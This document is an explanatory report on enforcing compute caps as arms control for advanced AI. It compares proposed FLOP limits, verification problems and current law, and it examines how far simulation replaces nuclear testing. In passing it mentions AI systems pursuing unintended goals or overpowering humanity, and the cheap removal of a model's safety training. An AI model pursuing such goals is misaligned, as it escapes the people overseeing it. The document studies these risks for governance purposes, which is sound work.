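# Enforcing limits on computing power as arms control

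## What a compute cap is and what it is meant to prevent

A compute cap is a limit on how much computing power anyone may possess or use for a stated purpose. Several groups of researchers have proposed one as arms control for advanced artificial intelligence. States would agree to ban the training of AI models above a certain size and let others check their compliance. In a rough precedent from the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, partly to slow nuclear weapons work abroad.

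No international cap on AI computing exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology needed for enforcement, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal concedes the two countries may be unable to agree on a limit that each could verify. Whether they can depends partly on diplomacy and partly on technical matters, starting with the units used to measure computing power.

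### Measuring compute

"Compute" means computing power, and it covers both the hardware and the calculations done with it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A cap can limit total FLOP, which measures the size of a job, or FLOP/s (operations per second), which measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips.

Some figures from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give a sense of the quantities. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 990 trillion operations a second. Training GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If chips run at 30% of their peak speed, which is the assumption Sastry and colleagues make, then:

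2 × 10^25 ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.7 × 10^10 seconds

That is about 2,100 years on one H100, or a month on 25,000 of them. Training runs have since grown, and the largest of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (quick, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the use of 103,000 H100-equivalents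 in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. At the end of 2025 its machines drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

The H100-equivalent does not reflect a chip's memory or how fast chips pass data to one another, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ a good deal in what their owners can do with them. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for comparing hardware that also covers these factors.

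### Training and inference

Training is the computation that makes an AI model. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a commission of the US Congress wrote for lawmakers, describes it as exposing a model to massive datasets until it can recognise patterns and make predictions. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A workload is any job a computer does, such as training, inference or simulating an explosion.

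Training a frontier model ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks, while running a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen. Inference still takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate of 90% for its own cloud service. The difference in scale matters for a cap because very large training runs are few enough that an inspector can hope to watch all of them. Once a run is over, the developer holds a file that anyone can copy. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that training is the best stage at which to control access through compute. They give the example of Meta's model LLaMA, which leaked onto 4chan despite the company's efforts to restrict it.

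### Two reasons for a cap

The case for capping AI compute rests on the idea that large amounts of computation produce very capable models, which are dangerous. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls predictably as developers spend more compute. Developers have acted on this finding, and the compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The harms that concern Sastry and colleagues include help with biological weapons and damage by AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended.

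A limit on training compute is a crude limit on capability. Scaling laws predict a model's training error much better than they predict whether it can do a particular task, and abilities can appear suddenly, so nobody can tell from a FLOP limit exactly what models trained beyond it could do.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability appear. Their own motive is to reduce existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

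The older reason for a cap is that computation helps people design something dangerous, although they must still build it. Weapons laboratories simulate nuclear explosions in place of some tests, and a government that denies a rival the computers hopes to deny it some of what it would learn from such simulations.

This difference affects how much a cap has to achieve. A state with an excellent warhead simulation still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and Sastry and colleagues point out that design information has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. They see no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip the expensive training and needs only moderate expertise to run the model. A cap on AI training may therefore be the last physical barrier, whereas a cap on weapons simulation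 is one of several barriers.

The two reasons overlap when an AI model helps to design a weapon. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, under a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A model that was good at designing pathogens and took a similar amount of computing to train would fall well below any cap that negotiators had set with frontier models in mind.

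### Why regulators look to chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. The usual explanation, which comes from Sastry and colleagues, is that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

Compute is detectable because frontier training needs so much equipment in one place. In 2024 it took tens of thousands of chips and dozens of megawatts of power. A year later, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described systems with more than 100,000 chips and hardware costs in the billions of dollars, drawing as much power as a medium-sized city. Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Nobody else can use a chip while one person is using its full capacity, and whoever holds it can cut other people off. Algorithms are much harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an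 encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent. Limits on compute are easier to enforce because very few firms can make the chips.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats this argument almost point for point and adds that frontier AI requires compute. Lamberth and Scharre had already made the related point that chip controls can work even if some chips get through. A prohibited developer needs a great many chips, so a few smuggled ones do little harm.

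These arguments are more convincing about hardware than about how people use it. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not reveal the workload inside, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines rather than AI supercomputers. Counting chips gives the speed of a fleet but not the total FLOP used to train one model, and Sastry and colleagues concede that methods for measuring that total were not yet fully standardised. A cap on owning chips is therefore easier to verify than a cap on the size of a training run, though most of the worry is about the latter.

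### What its proponents warn about

Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which measures, if any, would be desirable, and they devoted a long section of their paper to what could go wrong.

One question is whether controls would work. Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, and each unit of compute costs less. Small changes after training can also matter a great deal. One team removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single chip and $200. Buyers facing controls smuggle chips, rent them abroad or build their own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues answer the first point by distinguishing a fixed level of capability from the frontier. The fixed level gets cheaper to reach, but as long as extra compute keeps improving performance, the most capable models will probably still come from a few very large users whom a regulator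 can identify. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger lies in having the best model, but much less so if it lies in a particular ability that remains dangerous after better models appear.

They also worry about abuse. Records of who computes what could expose personal data and trade secrets. An attacker could take over a switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely. Whoever decides who gets compute holds economic and political power, and may use it to protect incumbents or silence dissent. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a shorter article for a general audience, three of the same authors call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and write that "some things are better ungoverned" (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024).

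The main safeguard that Sastry and colleagues propose is to leave ordinary computing alone. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips that factories produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The proposal also calls for reviewing the controls at least once a year and reserving them for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. Exempting consumer hardware protects nearly everyone's privacy, but it will also leave more and more capability uncontrolled as that hardware improves. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and expect society to use the compute it can govern to prepare defences against the rest.

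### The terms of arms control

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements among states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons or weapon features. A compute cap applies at the early end of that range, as do non-proliferation treaties, which restrict access to the technology behind a weapon. By contrast, the treaties that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on gas, aircraft, submarines and other weapons restricted the weapons themselves or their use, but not underlying technologies such as chemistry and engines.

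Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Enforcement is broader and includes everything used to make parties comply, from verification to penalties for a breach, and can include the design of the chips. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" for chips that can exchange data at full speed with only a limited number of others, so that nobody can join them into a cluster big enough for frontier training. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that no such chips existed.

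Breakout means leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, and reaching the forbidden capability before others can respond. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. For AI, it is the time needed to finish a forbidden training run. On the figures above, 100,000 H100s would repeat the training of GPT-4 in about eight days and perform 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. A state that lawfully kept that many chips for inference could finish a forbidden run before the other parties agreed on what it was doing. This is the best argument for limiting how many chips states own as well as what they run on them.

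### Five questions about enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the technical work into three jobs: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. The first two form a single question here because both serve to prevent undeclared computing. The other four of the five questions concern the wording of the rule, the checking of monitored chips, the passage of time, and the reaction to a breach.

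1. Can the limit be stated? Before the First World War states outlawed poison gas, but only when it came from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which as Lamberth and Scharre note was technically within the rules. Negotiators of a compute cap would have to settle which chips count, at what numerical precision, and whether two half-sized training runs make one large one. They might also cap something else entirely. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into research on more capable models.

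2. Can inspectors find undeclared computing, meaning chips that owners have hidden or that someone diverted on the way from the factory? Almost any restriction on AI research fails if the developer can do the forbidden work on machines that nobody is watching, as Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break down here first.

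3. Can they check what declared machines are doing? A state can change its software once the inspectors have gone home, which is far quicker than building another missile. It may also refuse a thorough inspection for fear of what else the visitors will learn.

4. Does the limit keep its meaning? Better algorithms let developers do more with the same FLOP, so a number that once marked off the dangerous models may later permit them. If the parties lower the number to compensate, inspectors have to find smaller facilities, and many more of them.

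5. Does a breach bring a response? Koopmanschap and Barten stop at the point of detection and leave this open. Yet states that keep arms control agreements mostly do so, on Lamberth and Scharre's reading of the history, because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. With a compute cap, an answer in kind would mean more of the training that the parties had agreed to prevent.

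## The caps that have been proposed for AI

Published proposals for compute caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early treaty text. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in every respect. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would also forbid superintelligence but sets a much higher limit, as does the plan *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could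 use to stop large training runs.

| Proposal | Training limit | Speed limit | Where reporting, monitoring or licensing starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | none | 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | not separately stated |
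| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, which also lists 10^25 as a strict limit for Al Ramiah and colleagues. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. But the 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues introduces that number as an example of what regulators might use to trigger closer scrutiny, so this row is weaker evidence of a proposed ban than the others.

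The speed limits are hard to compare because they apply to different things. MIRI would let no one keep more than 16 chips outside a monitored building. Aguirre would let a finished AI system run at no more than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI roughly where it stood in 2025. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a system able to overpower humanity, and that setting the limit too high could be a fatal mistake. They therefore chose a limit below the level at which they expect current algorithms to become dangerous, which leaves some margin in case algorithms improve.

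Several well-known models are over that limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 5 × 10^24. GPT-4 took 20 times the limit, and the largest training runs of 2025 probably took 100 times the limit. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year.

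States would not have to delete any of these models. Many have published weights, which cannot be recalled, so the draft treaty lets people keep using the models and restricts only large amounts of further training. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. That treaty went further than theirs by making the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

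A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer's government would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient because it let the developer go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days.

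Aguirre means his cap of 10^27 FLOP to prevent a later step, a runaway from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He chose that number because it was larger than any training run at the time. In his chapter *How to not build AGI*, he concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent very disruptive AI unless the limit is quite low. He relies on other rules for that. Companies would bear strict liability (responsibility for harm even without fault) for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and would need government approval of a safety plan before training one.

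The proposals differ widely in how they would treat a training run of 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's agreement would forbid it, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence, and Aguirre's proposal would require a report, plus approval if the system was considered dangerous on other grounds. The main disagreement is over whether governments can manage AI somewhat beyond today's level. Scher and colleagues doubt it, partly because inspectors would have to police inference as well as training if a model were dangerous merely to run.

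Limits set just above the frontier also tend to rise with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) associated models that have "potential for major harm" with 10^26 FLOP, five times what GPT-4 had used. Two years later Aguirre, who leads the same institute, proposed a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Even that may leave little headroom, because the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used in 2025 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days if they ran at 30% of peak speed and did nothing else.

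### What counts towards the total

Miotti and Wasil defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Most of the arithmetic in modern training uses 16 bits or fewer, so a very large run might hardly count under a literal reading of the treaty. The early ban on poison gas had a similar loophole. Scher and colleagues close this one by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

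Developers could also try to keep the final training run small by doing the compute-intensive work beforehand. In distillation, for instance, they train a small model on the output of a large one. Aguirre's accounting adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total, along with the compute spent on preparing data and on fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). It excludes trial models that were examined and discarded. This total is harder to evade, but an inspector would need the history of a model and of every model that contributed to it.

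### Why 16 chips

To stop people from exceeding the total limit on unwatched machines, MIRI's draft keeps those machines too slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues assume that a determined developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit, and gets half of the theoretical speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

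10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2 years

At 30% of the 16-bit speed, the assumption used earlier for GPT-4, the same chips would need 24 days and 6.7 years.

The owner of 16 chips can reach the monitoring threshold in a few weeks at most without any inspector knowing. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider models of that size harmless for now. Reaching the forbidden size with 16 chips would take years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. The total limit depends on the cluster limit, because inspectors would otherwise have to look for forbidden runs on every AI chip in the world. The cluster limit also needs the total limit, since monitoring alone wouldn't stop a large data centre from training whatever its owner liked.

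A higher cap makes the inspectors' job easier. Aguirre would place clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, under remote supervision. A cluster just below that speed would need 32 years at full speed to reach his limit of 10^27 FLOP. He can leave clusters sixty times larger than MIRI would unsupervised and still have a much wider margin before one reaches his cap. Scher and colleagues expect data centres of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those below 100 to be hard. They set their threshold at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even less feasible to enforce.

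The two-year figure also holds only if nobody combines clusters. Ten hidden sites with 16 chips each could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks if they worked together without losing speed. MIRI's draft forbids this by treating chips networked for a shared job as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to find the link. Training used to need very fast connections between chips, which kept it in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind in which training across separate groups of chips produced comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If that holds for larger models, the limit on cluster size will give much less protection than the two-year figure suggests.

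### Limiting the share spent on research

Two proposals from November 2026 would let a company own as many chips as it liked but limit the share of its computing power it could use to make AI more capable. Lifland gives a 10% cap as an example. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

The company would record every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Outside auditors would check them. "Capabilities research" covers training better models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, and running the company's own AI systems to help with any of these.

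Lifland's main reason for limiting research as well as training runs is what he calls a "software overhang". If a government only delays the large runs, researchers keep improving their methods in small experiments. Those improvements accumulate unused, and AI may advance suddenly once the government approves a run. Other countries could also steal the methods in the meantime. A share limit slows the experiments too, and it costs a company less than switching chips off because the company can sell the freed compute to customers.

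How much would it slow progress? *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a model with which to estimate this. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a company has to quadruple its research compute to go twice as fast. On that assumption, cutting the share from 66% to 20% leaves research at about 55% of its former pace:

√(0.20 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 0.55

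In the model, a company's total compute also doubles every six months. After about ten months, 20% of the larger total would equal 66% of the original one, and research would return to its old pace. This would happen sooner if AI systems had become better at helping with research in the meantime. Progress would still be slower than without the limit, but a fixed share would not stop research from speeding up. The parties would have to keep lowering the share or limit the number of chips as well.

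*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers compute shares that change when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. It notes that any such rule requires inspectors to distinguish between capabilities research, safety research and inference, which is difficult because some safety work also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but discourages some useful safety work. Companies have little practice at making these distinctions. Anthropic based its estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety on best-effort labels for a single week.

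Inspectors have more to check under a share limit than under a ban on large runs. They have to know what nearly all of a company's chips are doing, including the thousands of small jobs they could ignore under a FLOP limit.

### Conditions for lifting a cap

Proponents of a cap generally see it as temporary but are vague about what should end it. Miotti and Wasil would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. Aguirre would allow a higher limit given something like provable guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). They would also want a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments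 might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI's researchers think all this could take decades.

None of these is a test that a government could clearly pass or fail, so a great deal depends on who decides. The earlier MIRI draft gave most decisions to a majority of a 15-member council. The later one gives the United States and China a veto each, which is probably more realistic, since neither is likely to let other countries outvote it. But either could then keep the cap in place after the other thought it unnecessary, or block a tightening that inspectors considered urgent. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

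If factories keep making chips while a cap is in force, developers will have more compute when it ends than when it began. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models one laboratory that pauses, resumes with more compute, and then moves through the later stages faster than if it had never stopped. A 12-month pause at the very start still reduces total risk in this simulation, although such catching up is often used as an argument against pauses. The pause adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk while the laboratory waits, but subtracts 0.201 afterwards because the laboratory spends less time holding each dangerous AI model. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases total risk.

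The favourable result depends on the assumption that hurrying does not make each step more dangerous. That seems optimistic for a laboratory racing to make up a lost year, and the paper acknowledges that its conclusion could reverse if the assumption is wrong.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The compute thresholds in force in the European Union and American states trigger legal duties, but none of them forbids a training run for using too much compute.

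The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Military AI is exempt, which would be a large omission in an arms control agreement.

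California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies use this framework to disclose how they divide their compute. In December 2025, New York adopted a law with the same compute threshold.

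President Biden's 2023 executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a second reporting trigger, for data centres with a theoretical speed of 10^20 FLOP/s and very fast internal networks, and warns that developers might avoid it by spreading a run over several sites. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

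The tenfold gap between the European and American numbers mainly affects which companies have to comply. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies, including Mistral in France, had spent over $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

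### Whether FLOP measures danger

Researchers disagreed about these legal thresholds in 2024. That July, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds as governments were using them would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often beat larger ones from a year or so before. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold on training compute may miss much of the gain.

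Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but thought it was the best one available for a first check. A regulator can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted a threshold to pick out models for closer examination, and said regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

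Hooker's objection has become stronger since. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier in 2025 with a fifth of the training compute GPT-4 used two years earlier, and it falls below the EU's threshold. The usual alternative to a FLOP threshold is to test what models can do, but a model must exist before anyone can test it, which is a drawback for a ban. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but for this reason they propose limiting compute instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of, although they would still use tests to decide when to lower the threshold.

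Heim and Koessler's defence is hard to apply to a compute cap. When a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money but the regulator can still let the model through, whereas a ban prevents the model from being built. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by allowing exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. It offers less protection against the opposite error, missing a dangerous model that needs less than 10^22 FLOP, because developers could train one without telling anybody.

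## What simulation can replace in a weapons programme

The older case for limiting compute depends on the assumption that a government with powerful computers can develop nuclear weapons without test explosions. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its experience is the best public evidence of how far that is true. Computers have proved very useful for maintaining weapons it had already tested. They are much less useful to a country building its first bomb, and the chemical and biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century hardly used them.

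### How stockpile stewardship works

The United States set off 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, as Losey recounts in *Experts* (2025). President George H. W. Bush then declared a temporary moratorium, and his successors kept it. The weapons laboratories still had to assure the government that ageing warheads would work. They do this through a programme called "stockpile stewardship", run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads.

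Technicians take warheads apart to look for signs of ageing, and physicists study how the materials behave. Some of the experiments, at the former test site in Nevada, are "subcritical", meaning that no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs, so there is no nuclear yield (Hoover Institution). The laboratories also take X-ray pictures of weapon components as they implode (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025).

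The measurements go into computer codes, programs that calculate the course of an explosion. To check a code, scientists run it on an old test and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. If the two disagree, something is wrong with the physics in the code, and finding the mistake may take another experiment. Once the code reproduces the old tests well enough, scientists run it on the warhead as it is now, including its aged parts. The result becomes less trustworthy as the warhead drifts further from anything the country has exploded.

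In 2026 Sandia National Laboratories applied the same method to a new nuclear weapons transporter, loading it with mock warheads and using rockets to drive it into a barrier. The engineers will use the data to build a simulation of many other crashes, according to *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026). They could not stage all of those crashes, but they would have little reason to trust the simulation without data from a real one.

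Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess whether there is a technical reason to resume testing. If a president ordered an underground test, NNSA would need six to ten months to prepare a simple one and 24 to 36 months to prepare a full one, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

### From teraflops to exaflops

In the late 1990s American officials estimated that a full three-dimensional model of a nuclear explosion needed about a trillion operations a second, or one teraflop. No computer was that fast when the Energy Department started its Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995. ASCI Red was the fastest computer in the world from 1997 to 2000. Two of its successors peaked at just over 3 teraflops, and ASCI White reached 12 teraflops in 2000.

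The programme's current flagship supercomputer is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* gives its cost as $600 million and its planned speed as more than 2 exaflops (2 × 10^18 operations a second). That speed is about 160,000 times that of ASCI White.

The gain in detail is much smaller. A simulation that is ten times finer needs ten times as many points in each of three directions, and it also has to advance in time steps a tenth as long:

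10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10^4 times the work

By the same rule, a computer 160,000 times faster can run a simulation at about 20 times the resolution (20^4 = 160,000), and only if all the extra speed goes into resolution. A bigger machine does not remove this limit, because extra processors can share the extra points but the time steps have to follow one another. A committee of the US National Academies, quoted by The Next Platform, says that a simulation which now takes several weeks would take a year or more at ten times the resolution.

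Peak speed also overstates how much faster newer machines run weapons codes. These codes fetch a lot of data from memory, and chips have improved less at that than at arithmetic. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) adds that NNSA has less influence over chip design than it once did, because chipmakers now design for AI and cloud companies. It also reports credible evidence that China had exascale computers before the United States did.

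Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos National Laboratory, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. NNSA (2026) expects them to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. They are meant to run AI agents as well as conventional simulations.

### Old designs and new ones

Simulation can replace testing most easily when a laboratory is maintaining a design it has already tested. The scientists have records from that design's test explosions, and only have to work out whether an ageing part would change how the weapon performs.

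Altering a design is harder. A small change leaves the weapon close to the version that was tested, and in the 1990s American officials thought simpler two-dimensional models might be good enough. A large change requires three-dimensional models, and even these are used partly outside the range in which anyone has checked them.

Simulation is weakest for new designs that have never been tested, which is the case that worries people who want to limit weapons computing. A faster computer will give a more detailed prediction, but designers have no test of the design to compare it with. The United States has been cautious about untested designs, despite having the best test records in the world. Its planned W93 submarine warhead is new, but NNSA has said the key nuclear components will be based on previously tested designs.

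The value of a weapons supercomputer depends a good deal on how much test data its owner has. The Soviet Union carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only 45. In the late 1990s the US Energy Department judged that China, if it stopped testing, would need powerful computers more than any other country, because it had so little test data to guide its models. Stolen American test data would have greatly reduced the computing power it needed. Data and computing power can therefore partly replace each other, but a country with no test data cannot make up for the lack by buying a faster computer. Outsiders cannot easily judge how accurate the simulation codes are, because the records needed to check them are secret.

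Countries built nuclear weapons before they had computers. The Manhattan Project relied on large teams of people doing calculations, some of them in the offices of insurance companies. Nobody had tested the type of bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Next Platform concludes that simulating a nuclear explosion is apparently harder than causing one, noting that India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons without being supercomputing powers.

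A state building its first weapon can accept a heavy, inefficient design with a wide margin for error. It can also test the weapon to check that it works, as all three of those countries did. Computing becomes essential when a state that has given up testing wants a light, modern warhead and wants to be very sure that it works.

### The dispute over testing

At the end of October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein pointed out that the Department of War tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for warheads and constantly tests them without nuclear explosions. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "not nuclear explosions".

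The argument that followed is evidence of how far experts trust simulation. Officials responsible for the warheads have repeatedly said that they do not need explosive tests. Two of them said so at their confirmation hearings in spring 2025, before the order. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, said the Cold War tests provided the scientific basis for confirming that the stockpile works. Scott Pappano, the nominee for his deputy, said he would not recommend testing "based on the amount of data we have".

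The nominee to command US nuclear forces took the same view in March 2026, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May, Wright told senators that the laboratory leaders had again certified the weapons as reliable based on non-explosive tests. He added that the president might have "other reasons" for a nuclear test, the Russian state agency TASS reported.

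These officials have some interest in defending the programme, since they run it and it pays for very expensive computers. But the laboratories would presumably also get money for a testing programme, so it is hard to attribute the officials' confidence to budgets alone. However, they are confident in simulation combined with old data, for weapons the country already has, which does not show that a laboratory could do as well with computers alone.

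Opponents of testing also argue that resuming it would put the American lead in data at risk. The experts Losey interviewed expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed, which would give those countries a chance to catch up. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada said at the 2025 hearing that China and Russia "have more to gain from testing than we do". If simulation could fully replace tests, China would have little to gain from testing, since it has exascale computers too.

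The administration's public case for testing is mostly about parity. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, as saying that the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that breached those countries' own moratoria. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said in February 2026 that the United States was ready to match such tests with low-yield ones of its own (AFP, *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests*, 2026). Neither statement relies on a failure of the American simulation codes.

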